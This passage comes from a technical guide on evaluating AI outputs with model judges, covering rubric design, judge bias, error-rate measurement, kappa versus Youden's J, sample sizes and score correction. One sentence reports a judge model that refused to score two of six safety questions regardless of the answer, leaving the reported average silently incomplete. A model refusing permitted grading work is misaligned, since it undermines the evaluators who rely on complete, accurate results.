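The single rubric has the lowest average error on three of the four sets in the table, which is evidence for using a simpler prompt. RAND's headline result, that the single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points, instead reflects the benefit of a better model, because it compares the five judges with weaker ones that also used a single rubric. The weaker judges were Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading, on HarmBench, and GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA.

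Criteria decomposition did worse than the single rubric with every judge on both sets where RAND tried it. With GPT-4.1 on the essays, the gap was only 0.2 points. The much larger gap on HarmBench may partly come from how RAND built the expert scores. Three people had each marked a reply 0 or 1, and RAND added the marks to get a score from 0 to 3. If the three usually agreed, most expert scores were 0 or 3, whereas a method that combines many subscores tends to produce scores in between.

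RAND suggests that DSPy did badly because it fitted the prompt too closely to the synthetic examples. Some judges may also have had a simpler fault and given nearly every record the same score. On TwistDNA, four of the five judges had exactly the same error with DSPy, 18.8%, which would otherwise be a strange coincidence.

RAND and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to, because they describe different grading tasks. RAND's expert graders gave each essay one overall score, and the model judge had to reproduce it. A weighted sum of parts can miss that score even if the judge scores every part correctly, because the experts didn't reach it by adding up parts. Anthropic's dimensions are separate properties, such as whether an agent showed empathy and whether it explained the outcome clearly, and a team that wants to fix them individually needs a verdict on each.

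It also matters who writes the criteria. In RAND's decomposition method, a model wrote them and an optimiser weighted them. On BioTAQ, the items came from the experts' own checklist. Judging them one at a time helped Claude 3.5 Haiku and the two mini models, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse. Most of these differences could be chance, because there were only 48 answers. On TwistDNA, judging item by item gave worse results for all five judges.

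*Grade Like a Human* (2024) similarly found that detailed rubrics improved the grading of one set of student answers and worsened the grading of another. People had written the rubric that helped, and a program had generated the one that hurt. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites two further studies. In one, grading each criterion in a separate call tended to help, but more complex rubrics hurt. In the other, criteria improved when people added concrete examples and got worse when a model expanded them.

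Results for newer judges suggest that the number of calls matters less than the criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the same criteria one at a time and all together. Their main conclusions about accuracy and shared errors were the same either way. Separate calls cost about 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as grading all the criteria together.

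A sensible default is to use one prompt if the team only needs an overall grade, and a separate prompt for each type of failure if it needs to know which failure occurred. In both cases, people who know the task should write the criteria.

RAND also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts, three for the essays and three for the biology answers. After adjustment for differences between graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers, but the second difference was not statistically significant. Grading 47 essays cost $0.19 with the model and $300 with a person. RAND calls the comparison a small pilot, and it was too small to detect a 3-point difference reliably.

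### Several judges

Taking a vote among several judges can reduce errors. Suppose each of three judges passes 20% of bad outputs, and their errors are independent. A majority vote then passes only about 10%. Requiring all three judges to pass an output lowers this to less than 1%, but if each judge fails 10% of good outputs, this rule fails 27% of them. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source grading framework, supports both rules, along with weighted votes and a rule that passes an output if any judge does.

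These calculations assume that the judges make different mistakes, but judges mostly make the same ones. If all three pass the same bad outputs, a majority vote still passes 20%. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier judges together provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

Rao and Callison-Burch found the same problem with judges from different companies. They tested three language models and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for the permitted answers without an explanation. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. Combining the judges' verdicts never did significantly better than using the most accurate single judge.

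Some of these shared errors may be due to doubtful labels. Among items that several people had rated, 62 of 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. Even so, agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right. *Agreement Without Alignment* clarified rubrics without using human labels, and the judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people than before.

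A team should look for the best single judge before paying for a panel. A second judge can still be useful for finding disagreements, which a person can then read.

### Order, length and style

A judge that compares two outputs may favour one because of the order in which they appear. The 2023 study behind MT-Bench described this bias, along with a preference for longer answers and for the judge's own answers.

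Suppose a judge compares an old and a new version of a system on 100 tasks. It prefers each version on 40 tasks and picks whichever output comes first on the other 20. The new version wins 60 to 40 if its output always comes first and loses 40 to 60 if it always comes second. Running each comparison in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie gives 40 wins each and 20 ties. The pairwise prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) includes an instruction to ignore order and length. Such an instruction is easy to add, but checking whether the judge ignores order still requires running both orders.

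Length and style are harder to separate from quality, since a longer answer may be more complete. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a judge using the initial rubrics scored model writing 7.6 and expert writing 3.4. The rubrics rewarded fluent text that restated material from across a whole paper and penalised experts for details they had left out on purpose. After an optimiser rewrote the rubrics over several rounds, model writing scored 2.7 and expert writing 5.0.

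So the wording of a rubric can reverse a preference for model-like prose. But the optimiser searched for rubrics that ranked the expert text higher, so the final version may partly detect who wrote the text instead of how good it is. It could then underrate a model that writes well.

A judge's preference for its own style is most harmful when an evaluation compares models from different developers. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* warns that this bias can distort such comparisons, and a later section covers how far a correction can help. Krumdick and colleagues found that human-written reference answers reduced the bias. Using a judge from a different model family is another precaution, though it can still share a general tendency to favor fluent prose.

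### Lenient and strict judges

Model judges can be too lenient, as people often say, or too strict, depending on the judge and the task. The first two rows below come from studies that Gupta and Joshi describe. The last row comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), where experts and three judge models decided whether outputs satisfied rubric items.

| Judge | Bad outputs or items passed (*b*) | Good outputs or items failed (*a*) |
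|---|---|---|
| Language model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Three judges on rubric items, compared with experts | 2–11% | 51–78% |

The paper that reported the last result suggests that the judges were stricter about items that an output only partly fulfilled. The wrong answers in the AceMath test were synthetic, and real mistakes may be harder to spot.

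Scores on a scale can hide how strict a judge is. Rao and Callison-Burch found that people gave one set of essays by English learners a score in the top two levels 36.3% of the time, while Jev and the three language models each did so at most 4.2% of the time. If a team counted only those levels as a pass, these judges would fail nearly every essay. They could still rank the essays in roughly the right order, so a low average is sometimes a problem with the threshold more than with the judge.

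Some judges pass empty or irrelevant outputs, so the test of any judge should include outputs that are known to be bad.

### Changes between runs and versions

A model judge can give different verdicts on the same item when it is run twice. In a spot check by Rao and Callison-Burch, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 items, so 13% of the verdicts changed. Most of these items had more than two possible levels, and pass-or-fail verdicts would probably change less often. Luna runs only at a temperature of 1, which makes its replies vary. RAND set the temperature to 0, which reduces the variation but does not always remove it.

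A prompt that works with one judge model may fail with its replacement. With RAND's metaprompting method, the error on TwistDNA was 4.5% for GPT-4.1 mini and 13.3% for GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 is the larger model and did slightly better with the single rubric.

The judge can also change without the team's knowledge. Most of the model names that Rao and Callison-Burch used didn't specify a fixed version, so a vendor could update the model under the same name. If the new judge fails 20% of good outputs where the old one failed 10%, and a system produces 80 good outputs in 100, its score drops eight points even though the system hasn't changed. Teams should use a dated version if the vendor offers one, store the judge's prompt and settings with each score, and regrade a batch of old outputs before switching judges.

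### Checks against experts

Whether a model judge is good enough for a specialised subject depends on how it compares with experts. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of medical conversations, uses a model to grade replies against criteria written by physicians. *ResearchRubrics* reports that HealthBench's grader reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against human labels. A coin toss would score about 0.5 if half the criteria were met.

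Newer judges don't do much better on HealthBench. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three of them on a sample of it in September 2026. Luna agreed with the majority of the human raters on 70.4% of criteria, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 76.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 79.6%. These figures are percentages of matching verdicts, so they aren't directly comparable with the macro F1. The models were also cheaper ones, using a standard prompt that hadn't been tuned for medicine.

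Agreement was higher in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), where a judge matched human verdicts on 89.3% of 664 rubric items. Two of the researchers made the human labels, so this was not an independent check.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, and found that a model's grading differed substantially from the examining committee's. The models taking the exam scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the committee expected more than 90%, so a judge with similar knowledge would often have been grading answers to questions it couldn't answer itself.

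## Measuring how often a grader is wrong

Published accuracy figures for a judge were measured on somebody else's outputs, and most string and code graders have no published figures. To find its own grader's error rates, whether the grader is a phrase search or a language model, a team has to collect outputs, ask people to label them good or bad, and compare the labels with the grader's verdicts. Rewording correct answers without changing their meaning is a useful extra test for answer checkers, but it doesn't measure how often they misgrade real outputs.

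### Building the labelled set

Most of the set should be a random sample of real outputs from each system the team wants to compare. The team can add outputs whose quality it already knows, such as reference solutions, empty replies and deliberately broken answers. If the grader gets any of these wrong, the team should fix it before measuring its error rates. Those rates should exclude the added outputs, because planted faults are often easier to spot than real ones.

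If 5% of outputs are bad, a random sample of 200 includes only about ten bad ones. The team can find more by sampling outputs from harder tasks or weaker systems. It should record each output's source, in case the grader is more accurate on some sources than others.

Two people who know the task then label every output separately, without seeing the grader's verdict or the name of the system. *LLMpedia* (2026) used a faster method, showing experts a claim, the evidence and the judge's verdict, and asking whether they agreed with the verdict. With that method, people may accept a plausible verdict they wouldn't have reached themselves. Once both labellers have finished, they discuss their disagreements, and a third person decides any that remain. The team should keep the original labels, because they show how far people agree.

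Before anyone adjusts the grader, the team should split the set in two, with one part for improving the prompt, pattern or threshold and the other only for the final measurement. Suppose someone tests 20 judge prompts on 50 bad outputs, and each prompt has a true catch rate of 80%. If their errors are independent, the best prompt will catch about 45 of the 50 by luck, so its catch rate will appear to be 90%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that tools for building judges rarely keep the two parts separate. All outputs from one task should go into the same part. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) did this by splitting its data by question.

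The labels should be compared with the verdict the evaluation finally records. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) points out that a judge can make most of its individual decisions correctly while the program combines them wrongly. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a program recorded 190 of a small model's 200 trivia answers as correct, ten as retracted and none as incorrect. The researchers knew zero was impossible because they had read wrong answers themselves. The program had counted every "incorrect" as "correct", the substring mistake described earlier.

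### Error rates and their intervals

Suppose the measurement part contains 200 real outputs, 50 bad and 150 good. The grader gives a failing grade to 45 of the bad outputs and 6 of the good ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, 1 − *b* | 45/50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| False-pass rate, *b* | 5/50 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
| False-fail rate, *a* | 6/150 | 4% | 2% to 8% |
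| Youden's *J* | 1 − 0.04 − 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.74 to 0.92 |
| Flag precision | 45/51 | 88% | 77% to 94% |

A 95% interval comes from a method that would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The intervals for the percentages use Wilson's formula, where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of outputs behind it and *z* is 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

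The interval for *J* combines the intervals for the catch rate and *a*. Its lower end is 0.86 − √(0.114² + 0.045²) = 0.74, where 0.114 is the distance from the catch rate to the lower end of its interval and 0.045 is the distance from *a* to the upper end of its interval.

The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for small samples and extreme rates. If a grader caught all 50 bad outputs, this formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's would give 93% to 100%. For samples under 100, Arawjo also warns against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The paper's accompanying software reports no statistics from fewer than 15 labels.

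A narrower interval takes many more labels. If the catch rate stays at 90%, the interval shrinks like this:

| Bad outputs labelled | Grader fails | 95% interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | 17 |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | 12 |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% | 8 |
| 800 | 720 | 88% to 92% | 4 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many bad outputs. If one output in ten is bad, finding 200 bad ones requires labelling about 2,000 randomly chosen outputs.

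The mix of good and bad outputs matters as well as the total number of labels. In the worked example, most of the uncertainty in *J* comes from the 50 bad outputs. Using 120 bad and 80 good outputs would make the interval for *J* almost a quarter narrower with the same 200 labels. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, for example ten labels of each kind, and using its error rates to choose the mix. Their rule minimises the uncertainty of a corrected score instead of *J*, but the reasoning is similar.

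The flag precision of 88% applies only when a quarter of the outputs are bad. If only 1% were bad and the error rates stayed the same, about 19% of the flags would be right.

### Why raw agreement misleads

The grader in the example agrees with the labels on 189 of 200 outputs, or 94.5%. High agreement doesn't show that a grader catches faults. If only 1% of outputs are bad, a grader that passes everything agrees with the labels 99% of the time but never catches a fault.

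Real judges can come close to this. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge model-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it. The judges usually accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which made up only about 7.5% of the total. A judge with rates of 96% and 25% would agree with the experts 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that passed everything.

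Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest catch rate, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. At the same share of bad outputs, it would agree with the experts about 82% of the time. Choosing by raw agreement would therefore favour the judge that misses three-quarters of the faults. These models date from 2023 to 2025. Newer judges may be less lenient, but the same calculation applies to any grader.

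*Cohen's kappa* adjusts agreement for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement. The expected agreement, *p*ₑ, is what we would get if the grader and the people kept the same numbers of passes and fails but assigned them to outputs at random. In the example, people label 75% of the outputs good and the grader passes 74.5%, so *p*ₑ = 0.75 × 0.745 + 0.25 × 0.255 = 0.6225. Kappa is (0.945 − 0.6225)/(1 − 0.6225) = 0.85. A grader that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

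Kappa doesn't show which kind of error a grader makes. Another grader might pass all 150 good outputs but miss 11 of the 50 bad ones. It would also agree with the labels 94.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.84, despite missing more than twice as many bad outputs as the first.

Kappa also depends on how common bad outputs are. If the original grader keeps its error rates but only 1% of outputs are bad, its kappa falls from 0.85 to 0.30 while *J* stays at 0.86. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, reports a kappa of 0.85 for one judge on a common violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare ones. It attributes the low values mostly to rarity, which explains why they are near zero but not why they are negative. With two possible labels, kappa always has the same sign as *J*, so for the two rare violations, this judge flagged real violations no more often than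 clean runs. That could be chance, since the data contain only a few violations, and the raw counts would be more informative than kappa.

Reported kappa and agreement can cover different sets of items. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and report that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Part of that gap probably arises because their agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie.

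### Choosing between judges

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for choosing the judge with the highest *J*, or equivalently the highest balanced accuracy, which is (*J* + 1)/2. A higher *J* preserves more of a real difference between two systems, as the next section shows. Unlike agreement and kappa, it doesn't change merely because the labelled set contains more bad outputs. One of their examples has 1,000 outputs, of which 8.3% are safety violations:

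| | Catch rate | False-fail rate | Agreement | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 76% | 15% | 85% | 0.61 |
| Judge B | 57% | 8% | 90% | 0.49 |

Judge B scores higher on agreement, even though it misses nearly half of the violations. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75% of the simulations, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that best ranked the systems under test, compared with 67.5% for choosing by agreement. Adding labels beyond 1,000 to 2,000 helped little.

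The simulation gave each judge the same error rates on every system, but a real judge's error rates can vary between systems. *J* also treats the two error rates as equally important, so a safety team might reasonably accept a lower *J* for a higher catch rate. A small difference in *J* may also be noise. In another of the paper's examples, the preferred judge has a *J* of 0.225 and its rival 0.20, which is weak evidence for choosing between them. The preferred judge catches ten more of 200 violations but wrongly flags 20 of 800 clean outputs.

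Checking that a judge agrees with itself can't replace these measurements. Two of Norman and colleagues' judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were highly consistent across repeated runs but favoured answers in a particular position.

### When the grader gives no verdict

A grader's timeouts, unreadable replies, refusals to judge and "unknown" answers are different from wrong verdicts, and the team should count each of them separately. It can retry timeouts and unreadable replies a fixed number of times, and give the "unknown" cases to a person. If the system under test ignored a format that the task required, that should count as a fail for the system.

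Suppose that in the worked example the grader failed 45 of the 50 bad outputs, passed two and gave no verdict on the other three. The catch rate is 45/47, or 96%, among bad outputs with a verdict. Over all 50, it is 90% if the missing verdicts count as misses and 96% if they count as catches. A team should report the number of missing verdicts and both rates over the full set. It should also check how its software records missing verdicts. If the software records a zero, as in the OpenAI graders described earlier, every missing verdict on a good output becomes a false fail.

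Dropping missing verdicts is safe only if they are rare and occur at similar rates across the systems being compared. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, fewer than 3% of each judge's verdicts were missing, and the rates were similar across the conditions it compared. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), about 3.3% were still missing after two retries, but those came mostly from the longest outputs of two models, so dropping them could bias a comparison. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) found that its judge refused to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the answer. The safety average therefore covered only four questions, which the original report didn't mention.

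Missing verdicts can also change which judge looks better. In *SciIntBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the majority of three people on 91.5% of the 973 responses it judged, and GPT-5.5 on 90.8% of 997. If the 24 responses without a verdict from Opus count as disagreements, its agreement drops to 89.3%, below GPT-5.5's.

A low count of "unknown" verdicts doesn't show that the judge had enough information. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that judges often declared a claim supported or refuted when the right verdict was "conflicting" or "insufficient", both of which were permitted. The labelled set should include some outputs for which "unknown" is the right verdict.

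### When people disagree

Errors in the human labels limit what a team can learn about its grader. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and the labelers mislabel 5% of the good outputs and 5% of the bad ones. They then label 140 outputs as bad, of which 95 are bad and 45 are good. A perfect grader fails only 95 of those 140, so its catch rate appears to be 68%. A judge that shares the labelers' mistakes, on the other hand, looks better than it is.

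The team should report how often its two labellers agreed before any discussion, and compare that figure with how often the grader agrees with them. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, treats the reliability of its human reviewers as the ceiling for its judges. If people barely agree with each other, comparing a grader with them may be meaningless. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a model can replace human labellers, recommends against using it when the labellers' agreement score is below 0.2, because an uninformative model starts to pass at scores not far below that. If the labellers disagree because the task is vague, more labelling won't help, and the team has to fix the task.

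### Reading passes as well as fails

Teams tend to read the outputs their grader failed, but those can reveal only false fails. To find false passes, someone has to read outputs the grader passed.

Suppose a grader fails 100 of 1,000 outputs and passes 900. A reviewer reads 50 from each group and finds that 45 of the fails and two of the passes are bad. Because the reviewer read half of the fails but only one in 18 of the passes, each count has to be scaled up to its whole group. The grader therefore caught about 90 bad outputs and missed about 36, a catch rate of 71%. Using the unscaled counts, 45 of 47, would overstate the catch rate. The 71% is a rough estimate because the interval for two bad passes in 50 runs from 1% to 13%, which puts the catch rate anywhere between about 43% and 90%.

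### When to measure again

A grader's error rates can differ between the systems it grades, so a team can't assume that rates measured on one model will hold for the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested one judge on biology answers from two models and found a *J* of 0.38 (interval 0.28 to 0.49) for Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.25) for Gemma 3 12B. The intervals don't overlap. On mathematics, the two models' values were closer, and the difference could have been due to chance.

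Switching to a new version of the judge can change the results much more than rerunning the old one. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) used language models to review scientific papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus on the same 183 submissions, and Gemini showed a similar drop. Rerunning the same version changed at most five verdicts. Newer versions also aren't reliably better. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), agreement with human essay scores rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell from 4.5 to 4.6.

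Small changes to the prompt can change a judge's verdicts. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges the same items with two wordings of the same instruction, and ran each wording twice to allow for ordinary variation between runs. On all four tasks, verdicts agreed less between wordings than between repeat runs, and the drop was largest when the judge had to give a rating from 1 to 5.

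| What changed | What to do | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| A new system or model under test | Label a sample of its outputs and run the grader on them | Yes |
| A new judge model or version | Run it on the stored labelled outputs | No |
| A new prompt, pattern, threshold or parser | Run the changed grader on the stored labelled outputs | No |
| A new criterion for success | Relabel the stored outputs under the new criterion | Yes |
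| Nothing that the team knows of | Read a few recent passes and fails at regular intervals | A few |

When the team changes the judge, it can check the new version with little extra work by reusing its labels. But if it keeps choosing between prompts by their results on the measurement part, that part becomes tuning data, and the team needs fresh labels for the final measurement.

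## What an evaluation can detect when its grader makes mistakes

Once a team has measured its grader's error rates, it can work out how far a reported score is likely to be from the true one and the smallest improvement the evaluation can detect.

### How errors change a score

Let θ be a system's true pass rate, the share of its outputs that really are good. The grader passes a share 1 − *a* of the good outputs and a share *b* of the bad ones, so on average it reports a score of

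*p* = θ(1 − *a*) + (1 − θ)*b*.

Rearranging gives *p* = *b* + θ*J*, where *J* is 1 − *a* − *b* as before. A system with no good outputs scores *b*, one with only good outputs scores 1 − *a*, and every other system scores in between.

Grading errors therefore raise low scores and lower high ones. If *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.20, a system with a true rate of 50% scores 55%, and one with a true rate of 80% scores 76%. The two kinds of error cancel only at a true rate of *b*/(*a* + *b*), which is 67% here. Lee and colleagues derive this crossover point for model judges and warn that some reported improvements may come from judging errors instead of better models.

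When we compare two systems and the grader has the same error rates on both, the *b* at the start of the formula cancels:

*p*₂ − *p*₁ = *J*(θ₂ − θ₁).

So the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by *J*. With the same error rates, *J* is 0.70. True rates of 80% and 85% become scores of 76% and 79.5%, so a true difference of 5 points appears as 3.5.

### How many outputs a comparison needs

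A smaller difference is harder to tell from chance. For two separate samples of equal size, the usual formula for the number of outputs per system is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

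With a perfect grader, telling 80% from 85% takes 7.85 × 0.2875/0.05², or about 900 outputs per system. With the imperfect grader, it takes 7.85 × 0.3454/0.035², or about 2,200. The drop in the measured difference from 5 points to 3.5 roughly doubles the number, because 1/*J*² is 2.04. The rest of the increase occurs because the scores are closer to 50%, where they vary more by chance. If both error rates were 30%, the same comparison would need about 9,100 outputs per system.

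Comparing two systems on the same tasks usually takes fewer trials than testing them on separate tasks, but grading errors reduce that advantage. Suppose the better system succeeds on 10% of tasks where the other fails, and the other succeeds on 5% where the better one fails. Detecting the difference then takes about 460 tasks with a perfect grader. It takes about 1,770 with the imperfect grader if its errors are independent on each output, because many of the differences in verdict are then grading mistakes. Errors caused by the task itself do less harm because they usually affect both systems. For example, a test that fails every solution lacking a hidden function name will usually fail both.

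### A rare failure and two graders

Suppose 1% of a system's outputs have a particular fault, and the team wants to know whether a new version has halved that rate. The team can use a model judge that catches 90% of the faulty outputs but also flags 2% of the good ones, or a string check that catches only 60% of the faulty outputs but never flags a good one.

| | Model judge | String check |
|---|---|---|
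| *J* | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Flags in 10,000 outputs | 288 | 60 |
| Real faults among those flags | 90 | 60 |
| Flags once the fault has halved | 244 | 30 |
| Outputs needed per version to detect the halving | about 21,000 | about 7,800 |

The judge catches more faults than the string check and has a much higher *J*, but it needs almost three times as many outputs. It flags 90 of the 100 bad outputs (90%) and 198 of the 9,900 good ones (2%), so most of its 288 flags are false. Halving the fault rate therefore lowers its total by only 15%, and chance variation in the false flags can easily hide a change that small. The string check's total falls by half. A perfect grader would need about 4,700 outputs per version.

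Choosing the grader with the highest *J* is therefore not always right. *J* determines how much a difference shrinks, but the number of outputs also depends on how much the scores vary by chance, and for rare faults most of that variation comes from false fails. For more common faults, the judge does better:

| Faulty outputs, old version and new | Perfect grader | Model judge | String check |
|---|---|---|---|
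| 20% and 10% | 200 | 260 | 350 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 900 | 1,620 | 1,530 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 21,000 | 7,800 |

With these error rates, the two graders are about equal when 6% of the old version's outputs are faulty. If only 1% were faulty, the judge would match the string check only with a false-fail rate of about 0.3% instead of 2%. A small labelled set isn't enough to distinguish those rates. Even if the judge failed none of 150 good outputs, the 95% interval for *a* would reach 2.5%.

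The string check's advantage holds only if the new version doesn't reword the fault, as the politer model did with its refusals in the earlier example. If rewording cuts the check's catch rate from 60% to 30%, its flags fall from 60 to 30 in 10,000 outputs, just as they would if the number of faults had halved. The team can test for this by reading the judge's flags on both versions, which should include about 90 real faults for the old one, and counting how many of those real faults the string check also caught. If that share is much lower for the new version, the team shouldn't trust the drop in flags.

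The judge is vulnerable too. If it flags 2.5% of the new version's good outputs instead of 2%, perhaps because they are worded differently, the extra false flags outnumber the faults removed. The number of outputs it flags rises from 288 to 294, even though the fault is half as common.

A team whose goal is to find as many faulty outputs as possible, rather than to detect a change, may still prefer the judge because the string check misses 40 of every 100. For example, the team may want to correct faulty outputs before customers see them.

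### The ceiling

A grader with *a* = 0.05 gives a flawless system a score of 95% on average. A team that doesn't know this may spend months trying to fix the other 5%, which are the grader's mistakes.

When a system's true rate is close to 100%, most of its fails are the grader's mistakes. Suppose *b* is 0.20 and the true rate is 98%. The grader wrongly fails 4.9% of all outputs and correctly fails 1.6%, so three-quarters of the fails are false. Improving the true rate from 98% to 100% would raise the score by only 1.5 points, from 93.5% to 95%, and detecting that improvement would take roughly ten times as many outputs as with a perfect grader.

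When scores are near 100%, rankings can depend more on the grader than on the systems. Suppose a second system is good on 98% of its outputs and writes in a form that the grader handles well, so that *a* is 0.02 for that system. It scores 96.4% and ranks above the flawless system, which scores 95%. A team can check for this quickly by reading the fails, since a score of 95% on 200 outputs leaves only about ten. If most of those ten are good, the team should repair the grader before comparing more systems.

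### One score for several faults

Even with a perfect grader, a score that combines several faults can hide an improvement. Suppose 20% of the support company's call summaries have exactly one fault and the rest have none. In 4% of all summaries, the fault is a missing promise. If a new prompt halves that 4% and changes nothing else, the overall pass rate rises only from 80% to 82%.

| Grader | Old version | New version | Summaries needed per version |
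|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect overall grader | 80% pass | 82% pass | about 6,000 |
| Overall grader with *a* = 0.10, *b* = 0.20 | 76% pass | 77.4% pass | about 14,300 |
| Perfect check for missing promises | 4% flagged | 2% flagged | about 1,100 |

The dedicated check measures the same two-point change, but without the random variation from other faults. If the new prompt had halved the missing promises but made another 2% of the summaries too long, the overall score would have stayed at 80% and would not have revealed either change, however many summaries were graded.

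This *resolution* limit is separate from grading errors, so lowering *a* and *b* won't remove it. The remedy is to give a separate verdict for each fault that matters, but this creates more chances for a false alarm. With ten independent checks at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows a change when nothing has changed. Testing each check at 0.5% instead lowers that chance to about 5%. The promise check would then need about 1,900 summaries per version, still a third of what the perfect overall grader needs.

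### Correcting the score

If we know *a* and *b*, we can solve the formula for the true rate:

θ = (*p* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

A score of 76% with *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.20 is corrected to (0.76 − 0.20)/0.70 = 80%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues proposed it for model judges in November 2025. The correction works only if *J* is above 0. When *J* is small, chance variation can easily push the result below 0% or above 100%.

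The corrected score has a wider interval than the raw one because *a* and *b* are themselves estimates. If *n* outputs have only the judge's verdict, and people have labelled *m*₁ good and *m*₀ bad outputs separately, the variance is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + θ²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)²*b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀] / *J*².

The three terms in the brackets come from the limited number of judged outputs, the uncertainty in *a* and the uncertainty in *b*. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side of the estimate.

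Suppose a judge grades 1,000 outputs and passes 76%. People have labelled another 200 outputs of the same system, 160 as good and 40 as bad. The judge failed 16 of the good ones and passed 8 of the bad ones. Correcting for these errors gives a score of 80%, with an interval from 73% to 87%. (Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for limited samples, which here move each end of the interval by less than a point.) If the team ignored the judge's errors, it would report 76% with an interval from 73% to 79%, which looks more precise but excludes the corrected score.

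Grading more outputs with the judge helps little. Even with an unlimited number, the corrected interval would extend 6.4 points on each side, because the 200 labels limit how precisely we can estimate *a* and *b*. In this example, the 200 labels alone, treated as a simple random sample, would give 80% plus or minus 5.5 points, a narrower interval than the judge and correction can give.

Lee and colleagues calculate that, if the two error rates are equal and the judge can grade unlimited outputs, the corrected score has a lower variance than the labels alone only when the true rate is in a range around 50%. At a true rate of 80%, both error rates must be below about 11% for the variance to be lower. If they are above about 15%, it isn't lower at any true rate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, though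 Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between answers.

In their experiments, the correction did remove the bias it targets. In simulations with *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.30, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of repeated splits of the data. But these intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to rank models of similar quality.

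The correction also can't restore lost statistical power. If the grader has the same error rates on both systems, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by *J*. That turns 3.5 points back into 5, but the interval grows by at least the same factor, and the comparison still needs about 2,200 outputs per system. The correction can't remove errors from underspecified tasks either, where the human labels it relies on depend on how each person reads the task.

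### When the error rates differ between systems

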